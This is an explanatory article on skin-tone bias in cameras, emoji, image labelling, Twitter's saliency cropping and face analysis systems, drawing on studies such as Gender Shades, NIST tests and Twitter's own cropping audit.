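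In *Evaluating Camera Performance in Face-Present Scenes with Diverse Skin Tones*, Borek, Schwartz and Spooner (2024) used three webcams to film two mannequin heads, one light and one dark, under the same lighting. Each head was next to a standard chart of 24 coloured patches. The cheapest webcam, a $50 model, did not adjust its exposure for faces. It reproduced the chart about equally well in both scenes but severely underexposed the dark head.

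The other two webcams detected the face and adjusted the exposure to suit it. This made the dark head visible, but the cameras brightened the entire frame, so everything around the head became too bright. On the scale used for colour error, 1 is barely noticeable and anything above 5 is clearly visible. One of these webcams scored 3.5 on the chart when it filmed the light head and 20 when it filmed the dark one. A person with dark skin would not get a good picture of both herself and her room from this camera, as a person with light skin would.

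The team then replaced the mannequins with ten printed faces based on the MST scale and added three smartphones. Errors in both the faces and their surroundings tended to be larger for darker skin. They also varied more between devices, and between conditions on the same device, so a buyer with dark skin would have found it harder to predict how a camera would perform.

All three authors worked for Imatest, which sells charts and mannequins for this kind of test and so benefits if manufacturers decide they need more. Printed and moulded skin also reflects light differently from real skin. But the large jump in the chart's error doesn't depend on how realistic the skin is, because it measures what the camera did to the rest of the scene.

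### What did Google change with Real Tone?

One of the three phones did much better than the others. Borek (2024) identifies it as Google's Pixel 6 Pro in *Equity in Camera Technologies*, a summary of the same tests. The other two were newer phones from other popular manufacturers. The Pixel 6 series was the first to include Real Tone, a set of changes Google announced in October 2021.

Google admitted in its announcement, *Image equity* (Koenigsberger, 2021), that it had "struggled in this area in the past". It hired photographers and filmmakers known for their pictures of people of colour, who helped it add many more portraits of people of colour to the data used to train its camera software. It also trained the face detector on more varied pictures, and adjusted white balance and exposure with the photographers' advice. Its engineers noticed that stray light tended to wash out darker skin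 more than lighter skin, so they wrote software to reduce it. They also used the phone's new chip to reduce blur in dim light, a common complaint from people with darker skin.

Most of these changes replace one default with another that suits more people, but the correction for stray light addresses a physical cause. Stray light adds roughly the same brightness everywhere in a picture. If it adds 5 units, a patch of light skin at 60 becomes 8% brighter, while dark skin at 10 becomes 50% brighter and so looks much paler and flatter.

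Google reported that its photographers rated the Pixel 6 best for people of colour in a survey comparing leading phones. These photographers had helped develop the phone, so their verdict carries less weight than Imatest's measurements.

Reporters' tests with real people gave mixed results. In ABC7 News' *Image equity*, two people preferred the Pixel 6 in one comparison with a Samsung phone and an iPhone. A year later, for *Cameras struggle with dark skin*, Velazco (2022) photographed three pairs of people in San Francisco with a Pixel 7 Pro, an iPhone 14 Pro Max and a Samsung Galaxy S22 Ultra. By then, Google had added more than 10,000 images to the data it used to tune the camera, and said it had improved how dark skin looked in low light.

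| Scene | Preferred phone |
| --- | --- |
| Couple close up, in the warm light of a Christmas tree | Pixel |
| Same couple with the lit tree behind them | iPhone |
| Couple on an overcast day | iPhone |
| Mother and daughter at night, in front of a bright shop display | Samsung for skin tone |

The mother in the last picture said the Pixel made her look "ashy" in the kind of light Google said it had worked on. The test included too few people to rank the phones, but it does show why the laboratory result isn't conclusive. Borek and colleagues measured how far each picture was from a target, whereas Velazco asked people which picture they liked, and some people prefer a less accurate one. Neither test compared a photograph with a colormeter reading of the person's skin.

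### Why are cameras still hard to test on dark skin?

Borek, Limbocker and Monk (2026), in *Validation of Skin Tone Test Charts with Real Human Data*, partly blame manufacturers, who still don't test and tune their cameras on a wide enough range of skin tones. The standard colour chart dates from 1976 and has only two skin patches, one light and one dark. It also has no face, so it can't show what a camera does after detecting one.

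Printed faces are meant to solve both problems, and the team checked how well they imitate real ones. Monk helped choose ten people whose skin tones roughly covered his scale. The researchers photographed each person under 12 kinds of lighting, printed a life-size portrait and photographed the print under the same lights. In the raw sensor data, most prints stayed within 5 units of the real person's colour, which the team counts as acceptable.

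The prints did worse in the processed pictures that people look at, and the largest errors were for shades 8 to 10. The gap reached 11.7 units on the edge of one dark face in an overexposed picture, where the print looked pale and washed out next to the real skin. Colours that are both dark and rich are hard to print, and matte paper makes this worse by scattering light. A manufacturer that relied on these charts would therefore have the least reliable measurements for the people whom its cameras had served worst. The team recommends the charts for laboratory work but wants a final test on real people.

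### From photographs to virtual humans

Games and virtual reality increasingly use characters built from photographs of real people, which adds steps where skin tone can change. Schneider and colleagues estimated the skin colour of people in 827 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection, using four methods. One averaged the colour of two squares on the cheeks, and another sampled the whole face and used its lighter areas. The other two repeated these methods after using TRUST, a program that estimates the lighting in a photograph, to remove the effect of that lighting.

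The team applied each colour to a MetaHuman, a realistic ready-made character for the Unreal game engine, using two recolouring techniques. It rendered every version under three kinds of light: a frontal studio light, Paramount lighting (another common studio setup), and a reconstruction of the light in the original photograph. This produced 19,848 pictures (827 × 4 × 2 × 3). For each one, the team compared the character's ITA with that of the person in the photograph.

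| Skin tone in the photograph | Median ITA error |
| --- | --- |
| Very light | 12.1° |
| Light | 14.5° |
| Intermediate | 17.4° |
| Tan | 22.6° |
| Brown | 31.2° |
| Dark | 49.4° |

The error is four times as large for the darkest group as for the lightest, but that doesn't mean the visible difference in colour is four times as large. ITA changes fastest when L\* is near 50. Suppose a renderer makes every face 15 points lighter and leaves b\* at 14. A very light face would go from an L\* of 72 to 87, and a dark one from 38 to 53:

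$$\arctan\left(\frac{37}{14}\right) - \arctan\left(\frac{22}{14}\right) \approx 12^\circ$$

$$\arctan\left(\frac{3}{14}\right) - \arctan\left(\frac{-12}{14}\right) \approx 53^\circ$$

The same change in lightness produces errors close to those in the top and bottom rows of the table. This doesn't prove that the real errors were equal, but the ITA figures alone can't show that they were not. A better comparison would use the direct distance between two colours, which the study also calculated:

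$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}$$

The terms under the root are the differences between the two colours in L\*, a\* and b\*. The team reports medians for this measure by lighting and extraction method, not by skin tone.

The study gives stronger evidence about the direction and source of the errors. Most characters based on people with brown or dark skin ended up in a lighter category, and few of the darkest stayed in theirs. Lighting made the biggest difference. For the darkest group, the median ITA error was 53.9° under the frontal light but 11.4° under the reconstructed light. The engine could therefore render dark skin fairly faithfully, and the frontal light caused most of the error. Some of this error arises because bright light makes anyone's skin look lighter, but a user who wants an avatar that looks like her photograph will still get one that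 looks lighter.

Removing the original lighting with TRUST also helped, reducing the median error for the darkest group from 56.9° to 37.3° with the whole-face method. The published results come from one game engine and one character, although the team saw similar trends with other characters.

### How did emoji get skin tones?

Emoji began on Japanese mobile phones in the 1990s. The Unicode Consortium, which assigns a code to every character so that text from one device can appear on another, added them to its standard in 2010. The consortium decides which emoji exist, and companies such as Apple and Google draw them.

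Early human emoji were mostly light-skinned. Miltner (2021), in *One part politics, one part technology, one part history*, counts only two exceptions in the set that preceded the skin tone options, a man in a turban and a man in a Chinese cap. Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2018), in *Self-Representation on Twitter Using Emoji Skin Color Modifiers*, instead state that all human emoji were originally yellow, but their later work points out that some companies, such as Apple, offered only white-skinned people before 2015. American users generally saw these characters as white, even though the style came from Japan.

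Miltner had better evidence about Unicode than is available about Kodak. She read 969 documents from Unicode's archives, including emails from a private members' list, and interviewed a senior member. He told her that the group had wanted to copy the characters already used on Japanese phones, and he called its failure to anticipate the criticism "a lack of foresight on our part".

The emails make that hard to accept as a full explanation. In December 2008 a member warned that the set included a few ethnic characters and left out most of the world, and others objected to the stereotyped drawings. The group responded by changing names, for instance from "blond person" to "western person" and eventually "person with blond hair", but the man in the turban kept both his name and his appearance. Miltner attributes this to colorblind racism, by which she means treating race as irrelevant to technical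 work and so leaving existing inequalities in place. Her evidence shows clearly that members knew of the problem and avoided it, though their motives are harder to establish from emails.

In 2013 a petition asked Apple for more diverse emoji, and in 2015 Unicode released five skin tone modifiers. A modifier is a separate character that follows a human emoji and changes its colour. If a device can't combine the two, it shows a coloured square after the emoji, so the reader can still see which skin tone the writer chose.

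The emoji modifiers use the Fitzpatrick scale partly because some national standards bodies didn't want the term "skin tone" in an international standard. They also regarded the whole subject as an American problem. Using a dermatological scale let Unicode choose names such as "EMOJI MODIFIER FITZPATRICK TYPE-5". Those formal names are permanent, but Unicode now also gives each modifier a short name that includes the disputed term, such as "medium-dark skin tone".

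Emoji have five skin tone modifiers for six Fitzpatrick types because Unicode merged types I and II into one light tone. Unicode's current guidelines give no reason for the merger. It reduces the scale's bias towards light skin, since it removes a distinction between two pale types and keeps all the darker ones.

Members also argued about the order of the skin tone codes, which ran from light to dark. One member said keyboards would probably list light skin first as a result, and proposed reversing the codes. He mentioned his Black daughter, who would see light skin listed first every time. Others mocked the idea or called it oversensitive, and the order stayed the same.

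### Who uses the modifiers?

The University of Edinburgh study by Robertson and colleagues found little sign that people ignored the skin tone modifiers or used them for racist jokes, both of which commentators had predicted. In a sample of 595 million tweets from 2017, users had added a skin tone to 42% of the emoji that allowed one. The two lightest tones accounted for 68% of the tones added.

Paid annotators matched the profile photographs of 4,099 Twitter users to the five emoji skin tones to find out who chose which tone. Users with the second-darkest skin added a tone in 82% of their tweets containing an emoji that allowed one, compared with 52% for users with the lightest skin. Most people chose a tone close to their own, so the dominance of light emoji probably reflects the skin tones of Twitter's users. When the emoji didn't match a user's skin, it tended to be slightly lighter.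 For example, users whom annotators placed in the darkest group mostly used the second-darkest emoji.

Light-skinned users chose a dark emoji, or dark-skinned users a light one, in well under 1% of their tweets. Sentiment-analysis software rated about half of the English tweets with these mismatched emoji as neutral, and more of the rest as positive than negative. Such software could miss a racist joke in cheerful language, but the researchers also read the tweets rated negative and found nothing specifically about race.

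### Is yellow neutral?

Unicode recommends a "generic, non-realistic skin tone", such as the yellow of a smiley face, for emoji of people that have no skin tone modifier. In theory, this lets users leave skin tone out. Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2021) tested whether readers see the generic tone as neutral in *Black or White but Never Neutral*.

In one study, 488 people in London, half of them Black and half White, read short tweets with a dark, light or yellow emoji, or none, and had to say whether each author was Black or White. When a tweet's wording gave no clue and it had no emoji, the answers split about evenly. For these tweets, adding a dark emoji led readers to choose "Black" 72% of the time, and a light emoji led them to choose "White" 64% of the time. The yellow emoji also made them more likely to choose "White", by 13 percentage points among White readers and 7 among Black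 readers.

The experiment forced readers to choose between two races, so it can't show that they would think about the author's race if nobody asked. It does show that these readers didn't treat yellow as neutral between the two. The team suggests this is because yellow looks more like the light emoji than the dark ones, or because people associate a default with the majority.

The team's own Twitter data suggest another possible explanation. Users with the lightest skin left emoji yellow in 48% of relevant tweets, against 18% for users with the second-darkest skin. If the two groups sent equal numbers of these tweets, a yellow emoji would be 2.7 times as likely to come from a user in the lightest group as from one in the second-darkest. Readers may have noticed this pattern, in which case changing the shade of yellow wouldn't make the emoji neutral.

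For some emoji, the modifiers also changed only the colour of the drawing. When companies introduced a foot emoji in 2018, the dark versions had dark soles, although dark-skinned people's soles are lighter than the rest of their skin. Designers had apparently drawn a white foot and recoloured it. Emoji showing several people posed a different problem because the number of skin tone combinations grows quickly, and Unicode didn't add couples with different skin tones until 2019.

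### Beauty filters and image search

Beauty filters change faces deliberately, so their designers have to decide what counts as an improvement. In 2017, users of the photo app FaceApp noticed that its "hot" filter, which was meant to make them more attractive, lightened their skin. The company's founder, Yaroslav Goncharov, apologised and blamed bias in the data used to train the software. If the pictures labelled as attractive mostly showed light-skinned people, the software would have learned to associate light skin with attractiveness.

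FaceApp first renamed the filter "spark", which removed an offensive label without changing the picture, like Unicode's new names for its ethnic characters. The company later withdrew the filter. A few months afterwards, it released filters that made users look Black, White, Asian or Indian, and quickly removed them after more criticism. These filters involved race and not just skin tone, since they also altered people's features.

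Complaints about other apps are harder to assess. Roth wrote in Revista ZUM that some people accused Instagram of designing its filters around a preference for whiteness, but she gave no measurements. A filter that brightens the whole picture will lighten everyone's apparent skin tone, even if nobody designed it to make people look whiter.

Image search can also favour light skin when users don't specify a skin tone. Someone with dark skin looking for make-up ideas might have to add "dark skin" to every search to find anything useful. In 2018 Pinterest, a site for finding and collecting pictures, began letting users narrow beauty searches to one of four ranges of skin tone. Google added a similar option to image searches about make-up in 2022, when it released the MST scale.

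These options save users some typing, but they don't change what appears first for someone who doesn't use them. They also depend on correct labels. If the lighting in a photograph causes the software to mislabel a dark-skinned model's skin tone, the picture may not appear for the users who most want to see it.

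## What went wrong when platforms labelled and cropped photos automatically?

Photo apps label pictures automatically so that people can search for them by typing "beach" or "dog", and social networks crop pictures automatically to fit them into a feed. In the best-known failure of each kind, users discovered the problem after the companies had released the software. Google responded by blocking a word, and Twitter (now X) eventually stopped cropping most photos.

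### The gorilla label

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. That June, software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas", a centuries-old racist insult. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label.

Labelling software typically scores each picture for every label it can assign, and the app displays the labels that score high enough. In The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), two former Google employees blamed the error on training data with too few photos of Black people. They also said Google hadn't asked enough employees to try the feature before releasing it. Their explanation is plausible, but Alciné's photos alone can't show whether the software reacted to skin tone or to something else in them.

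More than two years later, WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested the app on 40,000 images. The app found pandas and poodles, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, and Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked. By 2023, when The New York Times tested the app on 44 images, it couldn't find baboons or orangutans either, so Google had apparently extended the block. A Google spokesman said the app no longer labelled anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

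The newspaper also tested three competitors. Apple Photos could find most animals but, like Google's app, no primates except lemurs. It did return a picture of Gorilla Tape, because it could read the word on the product. Amazon's app answered a search for gorillas with various primates. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals at all, so the test could not show whether it blocked gorillas in particular.

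Google and Apple could probably recognise apes but chose not to name them. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, which searches the web using a picture, it didn't name the animal but displayed photos of other gorillas. Apple declined to comment, but an iPhone user had described the same pattern on its support forum in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019). His monkey pictures appeared when he searched for "animals" but not "monkey".

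The apps' current behaviour is less clear. The Museum of Failure, in *Google PHOTOS*, reports that Google's block remained nearly a decade after the incident, but the 2023 test is still the most detailed public evidence. Google Photos also seems to block other words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relays a user's complaint that searching his own photos for "cannabis" and "weed" returned nothing in either the new AI search or the older one. Searching for "hemp" brought up the pictures.

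### What does blocking a label fix?

Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group, supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". She argued that people rarely need to search for gorillas and that a single mistake can do a lot of harm.

The size of the service supports her view. In 2018, WIRED put the number of users at 500 million. If each of them had stored 1,000 photos of people, and the software made this mistake once in a billion photos, the software would have produced 500 offensive labels. Testing can't realistically rule out such a rare error. A developer who checks a million photos without finding one can only be fairly confident that the true rate is below about three in a million, which could still mean 1.5 million offensive labels.

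Blocking a label immediately and reliably keeps that word off the screen, but it changes only what the app displays. If the underlying software still confuses people with animals, the mistake can reappear under a broader label. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated systems, found an example in 2021. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril describes a picture of dark-skinned cartoon characters that an iPhone had filed under "Animal". A slightly altered version with lighter skin did not get that label. Google Vision, an online labelling service, tagged the darker version "Mammals" but not the lighter one. Adding a dark overlay to the skin of other cartoon characters usually made Google Vision label them as animals.

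These tests changed the apparent skin tone of a drawing without changing its shape, so they are better evidence about skin tone than Alciné's photos. But they don't show how often the error affected photographs of real people. Apple's software had also labelled a white colleague's children "Animal".

Blocking a word in one product doesn't prevent similar errors in other products. Years after the gorilla incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, a former employee told the New York Times. This time the company found the problem in internal testing and fixed it before release.

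Some words, such as "dog", are also too useful to block. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching his iPhone for "dog" and finding a portrait of his late grandmother, who was from Ghana. He had edited the black-and-white picture to emphasise her dark skin against a white shirt, and he suspects that this confused the software. He could only keep the portrait out of the results by deleting it, so he asked for a way to report the mistake.

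Google says it has improved its technology and diversified its training images, but while the label is blocked, nobody outside the company can check whether Google Photos still makes the original mistake.

### A thermometer that became a gun

In April 2020, AlgorithmWatch tested Google Vision on pictures of people holding infrared thermometers, which have a handle and are pointed at the forehead. Kayser-Bril (2020), in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*, reports that the service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". Something other than skin could have caused the difference between the two photographs, so the group put a light overlay on the dark hand, and the label changed from "gun" to "tool".

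Google apologised, but said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and no evidence of systemic bias. Google and AlgorithmWatch could both be right. The overlay shows that lightening the skin in one picture could change its label, and Google's investigation suggests that light skin didn't always prevent the error. Finding out whether dark skin made the error more common would require comparing error rates by skin tone across many pictures.

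Google responded by showing the label "gun" only when the software was more certain. Suppose the thermometer scored 0.60 for "gun" in a dark hand and 0.45 in a light one, and the service displayed any label that scored above 0.50. Only the photo with the dark hand would get the label. If Google raised the cutoff to 0.80, neither photo would. But the gap of 0.15 would remain, and an object that scored 0.85 in a dark hand and 0.70 in a light one would still be labelled "gun" only in the dark hand. With the higher cutoff, the software would also miss some real guns.

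Changing the cutoff is still less drastic than blocking the label, because the service can continue to label obvious guns. The cutoff matters most where a false alarm could bring armed police. In *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*, Kayser-Bril found that at least 11 local police forces in Europe were using software to analyse surveillance footage. None of the cities or suppliers he contacted had audited it for equal treatment. One supplier, BriefCam, replied that its software couldn't discriminate because it didn't use skin tone as a variable. But software can discriminate by skin tone without such a variable. In the thermometer test, nobody had to enter a skin tone into Google Vision, because the image's pixels already contained the colour.

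### How did Twitter choose a crop?

Twitter used to crop photos around any faces that its software detected. In 2018 it switched to saliency, a prediction of where people will look first. This let it crop pictures of landscapes, animals and text as well as people, and fit more tweets on the screen. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, a study by three of the company's own researchers, explain the procedure:

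1. The software divided the picture into a grid of points. A neural network, trained on recordings of where people's eyes went when they looked at pictures, gave each point a saliency score.
2. The software selected the point with the highest score.
3. If the scores on the left and right sides were nearly symmetrical, it cropped to the centre of the picture regardless of that point.
4. Otherwise, it trimmed either the width or the height to get the required shape, keeping the highest-scoring point inside the frame.

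The crop usually did little harm when a photo showed one person, but it could cut someone out when two people were far apart. The BBC recounts in *Twitter finds racial bias in image-cropping AI* that in September 2020 a university employee posted a photo of himself and one of a colleague. Twitter's preview consistently showed the white man and not the Black man, whichever photo came first. Other users got the same result with stock pictures of businessmen and portraits of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell.

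In the most famous version, Obama and McConnell appeared at opposite ends of a picture 583 pixels wide and 3,000 tall, with a white gap between them. A preview in the usual landscape shape would keep a strip only about 330 pixels high, too short to include both men, and Twitter's preview showed McConnell.

### Why did Twitter's first test find no bias?

Twitter had tested the software before release. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes how the company put two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. Twitter compared White faces with Black, Indian and Asian ones, and men with women, running 200 trials for each pair of groups. It found no racial or gender bias.

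Two hundred trials are too few to detect a modest bias reliably. If the software has no preference, each group should win half the trials, but chance will push the result above or below that. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of trials. For 200 trials it comes to about 7 percentage points, so a result of 54% to 46% would have looked like chance. If the software really did favour White faces 54% of the time, a test of this size would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it.

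Sample size probably isn't the whole explanation. Twitter later found that the software favoured women over men 58% of the time, and a test with 200 trials would have had about a three in five chance of detecting a gap that large. The first test may have missed it by chance, or its photographs may have differed from the later ones in ways that affected the result. The first test also didn't compare White women with Black women, the same-sex pairing with the largest gap in the later study.

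### What did the larger study find?

Yee and colleagues took photos of celebrities from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, and grouped them by recorded ethnicity and gender. They therefore tested for differences by race, although many users had complained about skin tone. To compare two groups, they drew a random photo from each, joined the photos side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pair of groups, which reduced the margin of error to 1 percentage point.

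Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports the results as differences from "demographic parity", in which each group wins half the time. A 4% difference in favour of White people means they won 54% of the comparisons and Black people won 46%.

| Comparison | Difference from parity | Selection rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White people and Black people | 4% | 54% and 46% |
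| White women and Black women | 7% | 57% and 43% |
| White men and Black men | 2% | 52% and 48% |
| Women and men | 8% | 58% and 42% |

The overall racial gap is an average of smaller and larger gaps. Given a White woman and a Black man, the software selected the woman 63.5% of the time.

Whether such a gap counts as unfair depends on how much difference a tester will tolerate. Yee and colleagues divide the selection rate of one group by that of the other, and find disparate impact if

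$$\frac{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{group } a)}{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{group } b)} \le 1 - \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. For Black and White people overall, the ratio is 46/54, or 0.85. For Black and White women, it is 43/57, or 0.75. A tester who set $\epsilon$ at 0.2 would pass the software on the first comparison and fail it on the second.

The team also scored each photo separately and then compared the highest scores. The preference for White men became a preference for Black men, and the preference for White women shrank, so a face's score depended on the rest of the picture. Yee and colleagues suggest that contrast was responsible, because most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. They also noticed that the highest-scoring point was sometimes an eye, and dark eyes contrast more with light skin. They call these explanations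 speculative, and they didn't check whether the eye-tracking data itself was biased.

### How a small difference in scores becomes a large one in crops

Suppose the highest score on one face is 0.51 and the highest on another is 0.49. The two faces are almost equally likely to attract a viewer's attention, but the software selects the first every time. Everyone who uploads that picture gets the same crop, and if it goes viral, millions of people may see only one face. Yee and colleagues call this argmax bias, after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest score.

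The same rule magnifies differences between groups. Suppose the highest score in each photo averages 0.51 for one group and 0.50 for another, and that these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group. If the software compares one face from each group and always picks the one with the higher score, it will pick the face from the first group about 64% of the time, although that group's average score is only 2% higher. If it instead picked at random, in proportion to the scores, it would pick the face from the first group about 50.5% of the time.

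With random selection, a user who uploaded the same photo twice could get two different crops. The team also considered averaging the positions of several high-scoring points, but this can centre the crop on the empty space between two people. In a group photo of AI researchers, using the second-highest-scoring point instead of the highest moved the crop from the bottom of the picture to the top. The scores were so close that they gave little reason to prefer either crop.

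### Did other companies' software do the same?

In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane tested Twitter's cropping software and the software that Google and Apple offered to developers. They copied the format of the Obama and McConnell picture, using faces from the Chicago Face Database, whose photos have similar lighting and expressions. Each comparison used 500 pictures. The table shows the number of crops that kept the Black face, then the number that kept the White face. Google's figures don't add up to 500 because about a fifth of its crops showed only the gap between the faces.

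| Comparison | Twitter | Google | Apple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black men and White men | 206 / 294 | 265 / 128 | 363 / 137 |
| Black women and White women | 91 / 409 | 209 / 180 | 396 / 104 |
| Black men and White women | 52 / 448 | 299 / 99 | 389 / 111 |
| Black women and White men | 256 / 244 | 196 / 193 | 385 / 115 |

Twitter's software chose White women over Black women 82% of the time, compared with 57% in the company's own study. Apple's strongly favoured Black faces, and Google's also favoured them in two of the four comparisons, while the differences in the other two were small enough to be chance. All three systems could therefore favour one race heavily, though not always White people.

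Prabhu and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as a fixed property of the software. They found that changing the shape of the picture, the lighting or the background could transform the results, and that a company could easily choose pictures that made its product look fair. For example, when Prabhu ran 92 trials on Twitter in 2020, using faces from the same database on a plain white background, the software chose Black faces more often. Yee and colleagues cite this result as support for their contrast theory. But contrast with the background can't be the only cause, because the later audit also put white space between the faces and Twitter's software still favoured White people in three of the four comparisons.

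People also complained that Twitter cropped pictures of women to their bodies. Test results for this complaint depended just as heavily on the pictures used. Yee and colleagues found that about 3 in 100 crops missed the head, for men and women alike, often because of a number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues chose 336 photos of women at red-carpet events, where company logos covered the background, and 41% of Twitter's crops focused on the body because the logos had drawn the crop away from the face.

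### Were the gaps big enough to matter?

A fair objection to the outcry over Twitter's cropping software is that the measured gaps were small. Among men, the software was 2 percentage points away from an even split between Black and White men. A viral picture can't establish how often the software favours one group, and most photos don't require it to choose between a Black person and a White one.

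Even a small gap affects many people on a large platform. If users posted a million pictures that each forced a choice between a White person and a Black person, a 54% to 46% split would mean 80,000 more crops showing the White person. The audit by Prabhu and colleagues also found much larger gaps in the tall format that users had complained about.

Yee and colleagues argue that an even split wouldn't solve the problem. Cropping a Black person out of a photo of two software engineers has a different meaning from cropping them out of a photo of two criminals, and the software can't distinguish between them. Even a system with no racial bias would determine how people appear without giving them a say.

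Twitter accepted it, concluding that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". In May 2021 it began showing photos of standard proportions in full on its mobile apps, and gave users an accurate preview before they posted. It also published the study and its code so that outsiders could check the results. Outsiders could not check Google's repairs to its photo app in this way.

With the change, Twitter lost some of the tidiness it had wanted from automatic cropping, and the change didn't cover every picture. Very long or wide photos were still a problem because they look tiny when a phone shows them whole. The picture of Obama and McConnell was five times as tall as it was wide, so it fell outside the standard proportions, but a preview would at least have shown the person posting it which man would be cropped out.

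## How large are the error gaps in systems that analyse faces and skin?

The most quoted error gaps come from tests of different tasks, and many of these tests did not measure skin tone. *Gender Shades* grouped people by skin type, but it tested software that guesses gender, not face recognition. The largest face recognition tests, and those of the British police system, grouped people by race, ethnicity or country of birth. Tests of software that diagnoses skin disease also group people by skin type.

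### Gender Shades and its retest

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested gender classification in products from Microsoft and IBM and in Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They gave each person a Fitzpatrick skin type, with a dermatologist making the final decision, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

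In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through newer versions of the three products and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows how often each product guessed the wrong gender.

| Product | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
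| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | – | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | – | – | 22.5% |

The error rates of 0.8% and 34.7% are the highest for each group across the three products. The 0.8% came from Face++ and the 34.7% from IBM, but people often quote them as if one product had produced both. The mistake hardly matters, since both products had a gap of about 34 percentage points.

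All three companies named in the original study had improved a lot by the retest, while Amazon and Kairos had error rates close to those the three had started with. This suggests that much of the gap was fixable and that publicity gave companies a reason to fix it. It's weaker evidence of how well the products worked on other pictures, because the companies knew what kind of portrait the researchers had used.

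The errors depended on gender as well as skin type. In 2017 Face++ misclassified the gender of 0.7% of darker-skinned men, about the same as for lighter-skinned men. A tester who compared only darker with lighter skin would have reported an error rate of 16.5% for darker skin and missed that nearly all of those errors involved women.

### What did NIST find in 2019?

Grother and colleagues tested face recognition and found hundredfold differences between countries in false positive rates. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. With most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Children and elderly people had more false positives than middle-aged adults.

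Most of the photographs came with a country of birth, but a set of American mugshots recorded race. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates, and Black and Asian people also had elevated rates. Black people had the lowest false negative rates in the mugshots, which police had taken with a standard photographic setup. In lower-quality pictures from border crossings, however, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates than others. Face recognition therefore produced more false positives for Black people, but whether it also produced more false negatives depended on the photographs.

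The NIST team did not try to relate errors to skin tone. To do so, it would have needed software that estimates skin tone from the pictures, and it noted that such software might itself work less well on some groups.

### How large are the gaps now?

For its running table, NIST sorts people into 50 groups by sex, five age bands and five regions of birth. It compares strangers from the same group, who are harder to tell apart than people who differ in age and sex. For each algorithm, it divides the highest false match rate in any group by the lowest. An algorithm with the same rate in every group would score 1.

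The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives figures for the leading algorithms as of March 2025. Other figures come from NIST's December 2025 slides, *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, and Grother's June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*. Both presentations use an algorithm from the company Innovatrics as an example.

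| Algorithm | Groups compared | Ratio of false match rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top performer | West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 | 358 |
| Average of the top ten | West Africans and Eastern Europeans | 23 |
| Average of the top ten | Women and men | 4.6 |
| Average of the top ten | People over 65 and people aged 20 to 35 | 2.9 |
| Innovatrics | Nigerian women over 65 and Polish men aged 20 to 35 | About 220 |
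| Innovatrics | West African and Eastern European men aged 20 to 35 | About 15 |

The top-performing algorithm had a false match rate of about 1 in 50 for the older West African women and about 1 in 15,000 for the Eastern European men. If an older West African woman's phone used this algorithm at NIST's threshold, it would unlock for roughly 1 in 50 other women of her age and region.

The largest ratios need some caution because they compare the two most extreme of 50 groups, and chance alone would push some groups up and others down. The Federation of American Scientists adds that small groups give noisy estimates and that dividing one noisy estimate by another increases the noise. Two NIST charts of the Innovatrics algorithm give different false match rates for young Polish men at the same threshold, 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 24,000. Some countries may also have more photographs filed under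 the wrong name, which would make correct matches look false. The average ratio of 23 for the top ten algorithms depends less on any one small group, so it's a better guide to the usual gap than the ratio of 358.

Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the federation that his company finds differences between racial groups of only about 1.5 times in practice. He may be measuring different populations or conditions, and he has a commercial interest in a low figure. NIST's measurements deserve more weight because NIST tests algorithms on private photographs that companies cannot train on and publishes the results for each one.

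None of these comparisons measures skin tone, and as in 2019, the gaps don't follow it closely. For example, in Grother's chart for men aged 20 to 35, the false match rate is about 1 in 1,550 for those born in Ghana and 1 in 1,600 for those born in Vietnam.

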